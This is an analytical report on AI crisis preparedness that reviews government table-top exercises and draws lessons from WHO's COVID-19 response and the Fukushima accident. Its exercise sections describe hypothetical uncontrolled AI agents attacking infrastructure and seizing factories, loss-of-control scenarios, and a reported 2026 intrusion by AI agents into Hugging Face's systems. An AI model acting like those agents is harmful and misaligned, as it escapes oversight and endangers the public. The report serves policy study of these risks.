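*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The organisers were the UK AI Security Institute, the Quebec AI research institute Mila, and RAND Europe, which is part of the American research organisation RAND. In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members. They used RAND's "Day After" format, in which players respond to a crisis and then, in a second turn, to news that changes it.

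In the simulated crisis, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The model's developer had public money and the government's open support.

The officials first had to work out whether they were in a crisis. Cyberattacks are routine work for a national agency until they become fast or widespread enough to threaten the country, and nobody had agreed in advance where that point lay. So the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Afterwards, they wanted governments to agree on thresholds before a crisis.

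They also needed to know how dangerous the model was. They had no reliable way to test it themselves, so they depended on voluntary, possibly biased risk assessments from the developer. The players suggested that governments could use funding and contracts to get more information from developers. A government would have to require this information in the contract from the start, because it has much less bargaining power once it has paid and attacks are under way.

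Acting against FlowGPT's developer would have embarrassed ministers, because they would have had to admit that they had supervised the company badly. It would also have damaged a business that they considered a strategic asset. The US government acted against Anthropic within about a day in June 2026, but the Pentagon had already fallen out with that company.

The players needed help from other countries, since both the model and the attacks crossed borders, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis. They also had to decide whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a general public warning or silence. For example, telling a hospital which program is vulnerable helps it more than telling it to be careful.

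### Why the open-weight model removed most of the government's leverage

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see how customers use it, close criminals' accounts and tighten the safeguards for everyone at once. A government can press the developer to do these things, or order it to if the law allows. So in the first turn, the players had one company to put pressure on.

In the second turn, they learned of a rival open-weight model that was just as capable and had few safeguards. Its developer could not see how people used downloaded copies, or change or recall them. An order to stop publishing the model would have prevented some new downloads, but the criminals would have kept their copies and could have passed them on.

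Such models spread quickly. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. A cabinet that spent several days debating its response would probably have acted too late to stop the spread.

The rival model also made anything the players had done about FlowGPT less useful. Restricting FlowGPT would mainly have hurt the company the government had funded, because criminals could have switched to the rival. The government could still protect likely targets, and one proposal was to simulate attacks on critical systems to find weak points. But national agencies had no baseline assessment of which systems were most exposed, so the players didn't know where to start. Defenders can also use an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

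### Robot Insurgency

RAND's American exercises involved a more extreme crisis. They are part of its Infinite Potential series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. Each run took two hours and required no preparation.

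The players first heard that a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading worldwide and had taken over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

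In the first turn, the players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible. They said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war, and that the United States should forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition, and if a rogue AI agent was, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, so a wrong guess might have started a war or driven away a partner it needed.

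Fear of further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

Every group wanted to shut down the riskiest machines, but the players did not know which ones those were or whether the government could do it. They asked which infrastructure to disconnect first and had to rely on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They wanted experts who could analyse a rogue model quickly, but many pointed out that most such experts work for private companies.

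In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Members of one group realised they might not be able to trust their own communications. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Some players thought the scale of the threat might justify it, while others feared people would wreck equipment the country needed.

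All four groups also wanted a back channel to China in place before the crisis. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could become one.

### Exercises with other scenarios

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe six runs of another RAND scenario in the same series. In it, China planned a $200 billion AGI programme and an American company claimed to have reached AGI already. The players had to judge whether such technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess them quickly. Players who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured an aggressive response, while those more worried about safety would have given up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

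Ten runs with 119 participants simulated the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the players' most urgent need was better early warning. In seven games about a Chinese influence campaign that led to physical attacks on AI facilities, players struggled to identify the attacker in time to respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* adds that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. Another 26 games simulated slower economic disruption. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced models themselves instead of relying on developers' reports.

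France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, also ran an exercise, for 250 AI and cybersecurity experts during the Paris AI summit in February 2025. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) describes the scenario, in which a state-backed attacker tampers with a supplier's video-surveillance model, eventually causing a false alarm that empties an airport. ANSSI (2025) counted 57 press articles afterwards and said they had helped to raise awareness of the risks, which is a reasonable aim but a different one from testing whether a government can cope.

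In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, simulated a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, with ambiguous intelligence and signs of foreign interference. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang, as saying there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these situations. He also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover them all.

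Two more exercises simulated wider security crises. FDD (2026), a policy brief from an American think tank, covers a NATO exercise on simultaneous cyber, physical and information attacks. The teams coordinated less well than a real crisis would require, and government ministries often worked "beside each other but not with each other". Members of two US House committees and their staff took part in a simulated Taiwan crisis with AI-backed cyberattacks on ports, railways and airports. They had trouble deciding which networks to defend first, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*.

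AI companies rehearse for crises in private. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios story carried by Ya Libnan, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were preparing for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. OpenAI confirmed that it holds exercises but said it did not treat the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Axios said the planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. That would be little help to a regulator in the first hours of a crisis.

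### What a two-hour discussion can prove

An exercise is a good way to find gaps in a government's preparation. If a minister asks which power stations are most exposed and nobody can answer, a single exercise is enough to show that the information is missing.

An exercise can reveal gaps in a government's plans only if the players know what plans exist. Of the 50 players in the Robot Insurgency runs, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The other 17 were current or former officials, but 11 of them played in the same run, and another run had one official and eleven analysts. A group like that may conclude that the United States has no plan even if it has a secret one. The European players were all senior officials, so their complaints about their governments carry more weight.

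The exercises are much weaker evidence of whether a remedy would work, because they had no comparison group. No second cabinet faced the same FlowGPT crisis with an agreed threshold, so it is unclear how much time a threshold would have saved. The players might have spent just as long arguing about whether the attacks had reached it. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players ready-made plans or a quick way to identify the attacker. That would allow a rough comparison with the first four runs, although the players would be different.

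Better measurement would also help. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley relays advice from the software company CYGNVS to choose measures of success, such as response time, before the exercise. Smith and colleagues report how many groups raised each subject, but not how long the groups took to make decisions.

The designers' expectations affect the results too. Smith and colleagues say they deliberately emphasised loss of control because the harm could be very large, although it is unclear how it would happen. Their co-author Joel Predd also wrote a 2025 paper arguing that the United States urgently needed contingency plans for AGI. Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria, who co-wrote the European report, had earlier worked on *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which argues for emergency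 protocols. In the Robot Insurgency runs, notetakers looked specifically for capabilities and plans that players wanted or seemed to need, so the exercise was almost certain to produce a list of them.

Players also face no real consequences when they recommend a step as drastic as an electromagnetic pulse, and they don't have to decide after two nights without sleep. But they may seem more helpless than real ministers would be, since a minister has a large staff and can telephone the developer.

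### Findings that recur

RAND's exercises are not independent of one another. They share a format, and Gregory Smith co-wrote all five of the Infinite Potential reports described above. The European exercises used the same format with different players and two outside partners. The other organisations wrote their own scenarios, so agreement between their findings and RAND's is stronger evidence than agreement among RAND's own exercises.

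| Finding | Where it came up | How far the scenario explains it |
|---|---|---|
| The government cannot check a developer's claims | European exercises, Two Moonshots, RAND's economic games | Partly: Two Moonshots turned on an unproven claim |
| Cooperation between countries is slow or poorly developed | European exercises, Robot Insurgency, Societal Warfare, NATO exercise | Partly: the crises all crossed borders |
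| Nobody knows which systems to protect first | European exercises, Robot Insurgency, congressional exercise | Little |
| There is no response plan | Robot Insurgency, Institute for Security and Technology | Little, but players may not know of existing plans |
| Uncertainty about the attacker delays or divides the response | Robot Insurgency, Societal Warfare | Largely: the designers made the attacker hard to identify |
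| Officials lose time debating whether they face a crisis | European exercises | Partly: the attacks grew out of an ordinary problem |
| Ministers are reluctant to act against a national champion | European exercises | Largely: the designers made the state its backer |
| An open-weight rival removes the government's leverage | European exercises | Almost entirely: it follows from how such models work |

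Older games also give some evidence of the reluctance to act against a national champion. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which drew on 43 games about competition to build advanced AI, also found that the interests of companies and governments were hard to align. However, those games simulated a race over several years, not an emergency.

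The events of 2026 are a better check because no exercise designer controlled them. After the Hugging Face attack, outsiders could not tell for several days whose agents were responsible, and then they relied on OpenAI for most of the facts. Both problems had also occurred in the exercises. The evidence on thresholds is less clear. The European players lost time because they had no agreed threshold, but the American officials who cut off Fable 5 in June acted quickly without a published standard.

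## COVID-19 and the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, dates from 1948. When COVID-19 appeared at the end of 2019, the WHO already had a treaty, an alarm procedure and long practice. No global body for AI has these yet. On 30 January 2020, when countries outside China had reported fewer than 100 cases, the WHO declared its highest level of emergency. Most governments waited until March to act.

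The fullest official account is the Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021). WHO's member states asked for this review, and WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, chose former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf to lead it. The Panel read WHO's internal documents and interviewed people involved in China and elsewhere, but it could not force governments to hand over evidence.

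### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations are a treaty that binds 196 states. The version in force in 2020 dates from 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic. It gives national authorities 48 hours to assess an urgent outbreak. They must then notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment if the event meets at least two of four conditions: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it could well spread to other countries, or it could well lead to travel or trade restrictions. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause would be both serious and unusual, so a state would have to report it even without evidence that it could cross a border.

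*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* points out that prompt reporting depends on a state's willingness to report an outbreak as well as its ability to detect one. States have reason to hesitate. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa.

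WHO raises the alarm by declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The director-general first calls an Emergency Committee of outside experts, and the affected state can present its views to them. The committee advises, but the director-general makes the decision. A declaration allows the director-general to issue temporary recommendations, which states may ignore. The Panel found that the Regulations do not require states to do anything in particular after a declaration.

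### From the first signals to the word "pandemic"

The dates and numbers below come from the Panel's report and the Emergency Committee's statements.

| Date | What happened | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission warns the city's hospitals about an unexplained pneumonia | |
| 31 December | WHO learns of the outbreak | 27 |
| 2 January 2020 | The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences almost the whole genome of the virus | |
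| 3 January | Chinese officials brief WHO's office in China | 44 |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments | |
| 11 January | A complete genome becomes public | |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China | |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that people are infecting each other | |
| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee disagrees; Wuhan locks down | 557 in China |
| 30 January | WHO declares a PHEIC | 7,711 in China, 83 elsewhere |
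| 4 February | Tedros briefs member states | 20,471 in China, 176 elsewhere |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 118,000 in 114 countries |

(The Panel gives 98 cases outside China on 30 January, rather than the 83 that WHO's staff reported to the committee.)

WHO learned of the outbreak by three routes within about a day of the warning to Wuhan's hospitals. Taiwan's disease-control agency saw news reports and emailed WHO, a monitoring system picked up a translated article, and WHO's office in China read a public bulletin from the city. None of these was a notification from China's national government. *The Lancet Commission on lessons for the future from the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sachs, Abdool Karim and colleagues, 2022) lists the lack of timely notification first among the failures of international cooperation. But a breach of the 24-hour notification rule is hard to prove,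 because the 24 hours start only when the national authorities have assessed the event.

Other countries needed the genome to develop tests, but it was not published until nine days after the Wuhan institute sequenced it. In recordings the Associated Press obtained for *China delayed releasing coronavirus info, frustrating WHO* (2020), WHO officials complained privately that China was sharing too little, even as WHO publicly praised China's openness. WHO needed China's permission to send experts to Wuhan, so it had a strong reason to avoid criticizing China publicly.

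The Chinese information also shaped WHO's advice. On 14 January, WHO wrote on Twitter that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of transmission between people. WHO had warned that such transmission was possible and recommended precautions for health workers. The Panel thinks WHO could have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people, given what scientists knew about respiratory viruses.

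In the Panel's view, the outbreak probably met the criteria for a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) by the time the Emergency Committee met on 22 January. The committee's chair, Didier Houssin, said that half the members wanted to declare one, according to Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020). The others thought it was too early because there were few cases abroad and China seemed to be taking the right steps. The committee's statement, published by WHO (2020), adds that several members were reluctant because of the "restrictive and binary nature" of a PHEIC, which made them choose between a global emergency and no alarm at all. The committee asked WHO to consider a level in between.

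UN News (2020) reported that after the emergency committee's second day of talks, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus called the outbreak an emergency in China but not yet a global one. He could have declared a public health emergency of international concern anyway, since the committee only advises him. In July 2022 he declared one for mpox, although most of the committee opposed it.

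A week later the committee agreed. According to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020), the committee believed that countries could still interrupt the spread if they detected cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. These tasks were clear, but the committee also advised against restricting travel or trade, and it wanted governments to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". That wording could have given a health minister who wanted to wait a reason to do so.

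### A late alarm or a slow response?

In April 2020 Tedros defended WHO by saying that the world should have listened in January, when WHO had sounded its highest alarm and there were only a few dozen cases in the rest of the world. The dates support him, because the longer delay came after the alarm. If the outbreak met the criteria on 22 January, the declaration on 30 January came eight days late. Another 41 days passed before WHO used the word "pandemic". Many governments took serious action only around that time, and the Panel called February 2020 "a lost month".

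It gives two reasons for the delay. Governments did not sufficiently appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and while the danger was uncertain, waiting seemed cheaper than acting. Many people also did not understand that a PHEIC was the highest alert WHO could issue. They pressed WHO to declare a pandemic, a term the Regulations did not then define. When WHO finally used the term, it said it was alarmed by both the spread of the disease and the lack of action.

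It is hard to tell how much the word "pandemic" achieved, because hospitals in many countries were already filling up. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), a chronology in The Lancet, notes that most countries began containment only after the virus had spread substantially within their borders. In *Coronavirus*, a comment for Chatham House, Clift (2020) asked whether earlier announcements could have influenced the course of events at all. If governments were mainly watching their own hospitals, a declaration on 22 January might have changed little.

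The Panel found that countries whose governments acted early fared much better, including New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Because of SARS, parts of Asia already had clear chains of command and central health agencies. The comparison suggests that acting early helped but does not prove it, since the Panel deliberately picked 28 countries with the best, worst and middling death rates, and they differed in many ways besides speed.

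The United States ranked first on the Global Health Security Index, an academic measure of countries' readiness, but such scores did not predict how well countries coped with COVID-19. The Panel says the scores took too little account of political leadership, public trust and the ability to adapt quickly. An AI regulator with a good plan on paper might also cope badly in a crisis.

WHO cannot defend all of its conduct by saying that states ignored its alarm. Sachs and colleagues criticise harmful delays in recognising that the virus spread through the air. On 28 March 2020, WHO told the public on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it took more than a year to change its guidance clearly. WHO replied that the Lancet Commission's report contained omissions and misinterpretations, including about the speed of WHO's actions. However, the Commission did not blame WHO alone. It attributed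 millions of preventable deaths to failures at several levels around the world, according to Medical Xpress' *New report details global COVID-19 response failures, calls for improved multilateral cooperation* (2022).

### The influenza alarm of 2009

WHO had faced the opposite complaint a decade earlier. In April 2009 it declared its first PHEIC, over a new H1N1 influenza virus known as swine flu, and in June it declared a pandemic. Most patients had mild illness, and many governments were left with vaccine they did not need. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly accused health authorities of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. In the medical journal BMJ, Cohen and Carter (2010) reported that drug companies that stood to gain from WHO's influenza guidance had paid experts who helped to write it. WHO had also kept the names of its Emergency Committee members secret.

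An official review led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found in 2011 that WHO had made mistakes, including this secrecy, but found no evidence of wrongdoing. The virus was also deadlier than it had first seemed. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but Dawood and colleagues (2012) later estimated that the total was between 150,000 and 575,000.

The criticism plausibly made WHO more cautious. In 2014 it took more than four months to declare a PHEIC over Ebola in West Africa. But internal emails published by the Associated Press in 2015 show officials worrying about angering the affected countries and harming their economies, concerns they might have had even without the memory of swine flu. In January 2020, the committee members who wanted to wait cited the case numbers and China's efforts, so it is a reasonable guess that 2009 influenced their decision, but nobody has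 demonstrated it.

The Panel describes a more general incentive problem, in which officials at every level see only disadvantages in drawing attention to an outbreak. If they warn early and the disease fades, they are blamed for the cost. Even if the warning works, the public may conclude that there was never much danger.

### Inspection, enforcement and supplies

WHO had no right to enter China to investigate the outbreak. It reached an agreement on a visit on 15 January, and its first team arrived in Wuhan on the 20th, almost three weeks after WHO learned of the outbreak. The Panel recommended that WHO have access to outbreak sites at short notice, standing visas for its experts, and authority to publish information without a government's approval.

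WHO could not make states follow its advice either. *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* cites a count of 174 countries, territories and areas that had travel restrictions by 23 March 2020. Scholars disagree about whether these restrictions broke the Regulations, which allow extra measures if a state can justify them on health grounds. Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* reports that a separate review found poor compliance with the Regulations, partly because of a "lack of teeth".

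The reviews also did not hold individual governments to account. The Panel did not blame China or Tedros, whom the Trump administration had accused of deferring to Beijing. Lawrence Gostin, an expert on global health law, called this a weakness of the report, according to Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021). Assigning blame would have been difficult for the Panel because it depended on governments for its evidence and needed their votes for its reforms.

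Cooperation was weakest where countries competed for supplies. WHO warned in early February 2020 that deliveries of masks and protective suits would take four to six months. No international stockpile was large enough to fill the gap, and by April, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical goods. Rich countries later signed their own contracts with vaccine makers for enough doses to cover their populations twice over. When the Panel reported in May 2021, fewer than 1% of people in the poorest countries had received a dose. COVAX, an international scheme to share vaccines, had started without enough money, when the wealthiest buyers were already negotiating for themselves. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not pass one billion until January 2022.

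Vaccine research went much better. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a non-profit fund launched in 2017 after the Ebola epidemic, began supporting COVID-19 vaccines around 20 January 2020, ten days before the WHO declared a Public Health Emergency of International Concern. The coalition had money and a clear purpose, and did not need to wait for a declaration.

### The repairs by December 2026

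WHO's members amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for states that had not rejected them. The amendments added a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert than the ordinary PHEIC. It applies when a communicable disease is spreading widely or is very likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems and seriously disrupt society, and requires a faster and better coordinated international response. States must also name a national authority to coordinate their work under the Regulations.

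The new level may end the confusion over the word "pandemic", but it does not solve the problem that divided the committee in January 2020, when members wanted an option *below* a PHEIC. Negotiators discussed an "early action alert" of that kind but left it out. The amendments also do not let WHO inspect an outbreak without the state's consent or punish a state that ignores an alarm.

The Panel wanted a new pandemic treaty within six months. WHO's members took four years to adopt one, the Pandemic Agreement of May 2025, and it is still not open for signature. Countries must first finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains. After that, 60 states have to ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

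The dispute over the annex is about trust. Developing countries want a guaranteed share of the vaccines and treatments that companies make from the samples and genetic data those countries supply. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want to let users access the data anonymously, which would make it impossible to tell who owes anything. In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that some delegations saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. France's global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks in November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment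 to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed May 2027 as the latest target for finishing the annex.

WHO has also lost its largest funder. President Trump suspended American payments in April 2020, at the height of the first wave, and gave notice of withdrawal that July. President Biden reversed this, but Trump ordered withdrawal again on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. The United States has also rejected the amended Regulations, so the new alarm does not apply to it. WHO's remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than WHO had first proposed.

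### What carries over to AI

Any country that a virus reaches can gather its own evidence about it. Thai doctors could confirm a case without China's permission, and once the genome was public, laboratories around the world could develop their own tests. By contrast, evidence about a commercial AI model stays mostly with its developer, which is largely why Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. Open-weight models are more like viruses in this respect, since anyone can examine a copy.

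Early notice could be even more useful in AI than it is for a disease like COVID-19, because a developer can stop a model that runs on its own servers, so one report to the right company might end the incident. The International Health Regulations allow up to three days for assessment and notification, which could be too slow for AI. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. Proposals to copy the notification duty for AI also have to deal with an extra step, because a government would need to hear from the company before it could tell anyone else.

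A company that reports a runaway AI agent risks an investigation and lost customers, much as South Africa lost its flights. An AI institute that relies on voluntary access has the same reason to be polite to developers as WHO had to be polite to China. The institute would also struggle if it could only declare a global emergency or do nothing, because the evidence in the first hours will usually be too weak for a declaration but too worrying to ignore. A lower level of alert could require companies to preserve their logs and check for similar activity while experts work out what has happened.

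## Fukushima and the nuclear safety regime

Unlike WHO, which had to ask China for permission to visit Wuhan, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) could inspect the Fukushima Daiichi power station without anyone's permission. It also had a response manual, an emergency centre near the plant and yearly drills. Yet within days of the earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011, NISA could no longer use the centre and had lost most of its information and the prime minister's trust.

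The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The earthquake cut off its outside power, and the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so it melted in three reactors once the cooling failed. Hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

Two Japanese inquiries examined the response. Parliament created one, NAIIC, which could demand documents and published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). The cabinet appointed the other, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, which set out its first findings in its *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011). The two inquiries agree on most facts but sometimes draw different lessons.

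### More than two hours to declare an emergency

Japanese law required TEPCO to notify the government under certain conditions, such as when a running reactor had lost all alternating-current power for at least five minutes, according to the Investigation Committee's *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*. TEPCO sent this notice at 15:42, a few minutes after the tsunami. At 16:45 it reported that the plant met the stricter conditions for a nuclear emergency. Prime Minister Naoto Kan then had to declare an emergency before the official response could begin.

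The economy minister and the head of NISA reached Kan at 17:42. The Investigation Committee's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) says NISA's officials could not properly answer his questions about the reactors and the law. Kan left for a meeting of party leaders, approved the emergency declaration when he came back, and the government issued it at 19:03. TEPCO later estimated that fuel damage had begun in one reactor about 13 minutes earlier.

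The triggers worked much better than the declaration. TEPCO only had to check whether the plant met a condition, whereas Kan wanted to understand the accident before he signed. NAIIC found that he did not fully realise the declaration was a necessary first step, and that nobody around him explained this properly. The Investigation Committee thinks the declaration should have come first and the details later.

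### The emergency centre

The government had planned to run the local response from an "off-site centre" about 5 kilometres from the plant. Many staff could not get there because of damaged roads and heavy traffic. The centre lost power and communications and ran short of food, water and fuel. Radiation then rose inside the building, which had no air filters although it was meant for nuclear emergencies. Another ministry had pointed out this problem in February 2009, but NISA had not fixed it. The staff eventually had to abandon the centre.

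The centre's head also lacked formal authority. The local headquarters repeatedly asked for some of Kan's powers to be delegated to him, but NISA's staff never obtained Kan's approval. The head made decisions on evacuation anyway. Only one of the prefecture's 24 fixed radiation monitors still worked.

Even after the tsunami, NISA could have found out more than it did. TEPCO had a video link between the plant, its Tokyo head office and the off-site centre, but hardly anyone at the government's response centre in Tokyo knew that TEPCO was getting information this way. NISA's staff there knew that reports were arriving slowly, but they did not ask for a connection or send anyone to TEPCO's office across town.

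### Forecasts that nobody used

Japan had a computer system called SPEEDI for predicting where the wind would carry radioactive material. The Science Council of Japan (2023) notes that in a 2000 manual, the government called SPEEDI's output "basic information" for decisions such as evacuation. SPEEDI needed data on how much the reactors were releasing, but the earthquake had broken the connection that supplied it, so officials ran the system with an assumed release. The results could show the direction of the spread and which places would get more radiation than others, but not how much a town would receive.

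These results did not reach the people who ordered the evacuations, who set the evacuation zone by distance from the plant, first at 3 kilometres, then 10, then 20. About half the residents of Namie, a nearby town, temporarily moved to places with high radiation.

The Investigation Committee believes that SPEEDI's forecasts could have helped towns choose a better time or direction to leave. NAIIC considers that, without data on the release, they were too unreliable for drawing evacuation zones. Both could be right. A forecast too rough to define a zone might still help a bus driver decide which road to avoid, though it could mislead the driver if the wind changed before the main release. Japan's new regulator decided in 2014 to base evacuations on measured radiation instead. The planning failure is clearer than the forecasts' value, because nobody had decided who would use or publish them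 if the off-site centre stopped working.

### The prime minister's office takes over

Kan and a small group of ministers, advisers and TEPCO executives made many of the main decisions on the fifth floor of his office. Senior ministry officials were gathering information in the basement and could hardly follow what the group upstairs was discussing.

On 12 March Kan flew to the plant. NAIIC says his visit took up staff time and disrupted the chain of command. The Investigation Committee found that it apparently did not affect the most urgent work, releasing pressure from a reactor, but thought Kan should have sent someone else. That evening he asked whether pumping seawater into the reactor could restart a nuclear chain reaction. None of the experts in the room gave him an adequate answer. A TEPCO executive telephoned the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, and told him to stop, but Yoshida pretended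 to obey and kept pumping.

Both inquiries conclude that the government should have left the reactors to TEPCO unless TEPCO was handling them badly. This is sensible only if someone in government can tell when the operator is making a mistake. At Unit 3, TEPCO's operators switched off a cooling system before they had a replacement ready, and the reactor got no water for more than six hours. Senior managers learned of the decision much later. NISA could not spot such errors, so Kan had some reason to look for facts himself. On 15 March he set up a joint headquarters in TEPCO's offices. It had no legal authority, but it gave officials better access to information.

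The takeover also made it harder to inform the public. On 12 March a NISA official, Koichiro Nakamura, told reporters that a core might be melting. The prime minister's office had not heard this and asked NISA to tell it about such statements beforehand. NISA went further and began seeking the office's consent for its press announcements. Some of its spokesmen then avoided the word "meltdown", and on 14 March one said the situation had not reached that stage. TEPCO did not confirm the meltdowns until May.

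Some local officials acted without waiting for Tokyo. The town of Miharu gave its residents iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. The prefecture ordered the town to take the tablets back because the national government had given no instruction, but the town refused. National experts had recommended tablets for people with high contamination, but the response centre in Tokyo did not pass on their fax.

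### A regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, can happen without bribery. NISA was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and it had less expertise than the companies it regulated. NISA and the companies had also told the public for years that the plants were safe. A strict new rule would have suggested that they were not, and could have helped opponents in court or forced reactors to close.

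NAIIC found that NISA routinely asked companies what they wanted before introducing a rule. For example, NISA told them they did not need to plan for a complete loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. NAIIC had to use its legal powers to get evidence of this because NISA had not responded to several requests.

The tsunami risk shows the effects most clearly. TEPCO had designed the plant for a wave of 3.1 metres and later raised its estimate to about 6 metres. In 2008 its own calculations gave a height of more than 15 metres, about the same as the 2011 tsunami, but TEPCO treated this as hypothetical. It gave NISA wave calculations in 2009 and again in March 2011, but NISA did not demand any building work.

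Capture weakened the emergency plans too. NISA left measures against severe accidents to the companies. The annual drills did not include a severe accident or a simultaneous natural disaster, and participants later said the drills had been useless. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body, began to update its disaster guidelines in 2006, but held back partly because stronger precautions might alarm residents.

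But capture is probably not the whole explanation. NAIIC's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. The Investigation Committee put more weight on the failure to prepare for two disasters at once. International House of Japan's *10 year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) argues that Japan's response to COVID-19, under a different governing party, had the same basic problems of crisis management and leadership. Health officials did not have the conflict of interest that came from decades of promoting nuclear power, so a nuclear regulator free from capture might still have struggled in March 2011.

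### From level 4 to level 7

Governments describe the severity of nuclear accidents with the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. A rating depends on harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that hold in radiation, and how many safety measures have failed. The country where the event happens assigns the rating.

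| Date in 2011 | Japan's rating | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | 4, accident with local consequences | An explosion at Unit 1, and an evacuation order for everyone within 20 kilometres |
| 18 March | 5, accident with wider consequences | Explosions at Units 3 and 4, and a large release of radioactive material on 15 March |
| 12 April | 7, major accident | Officials had estimated the total release |

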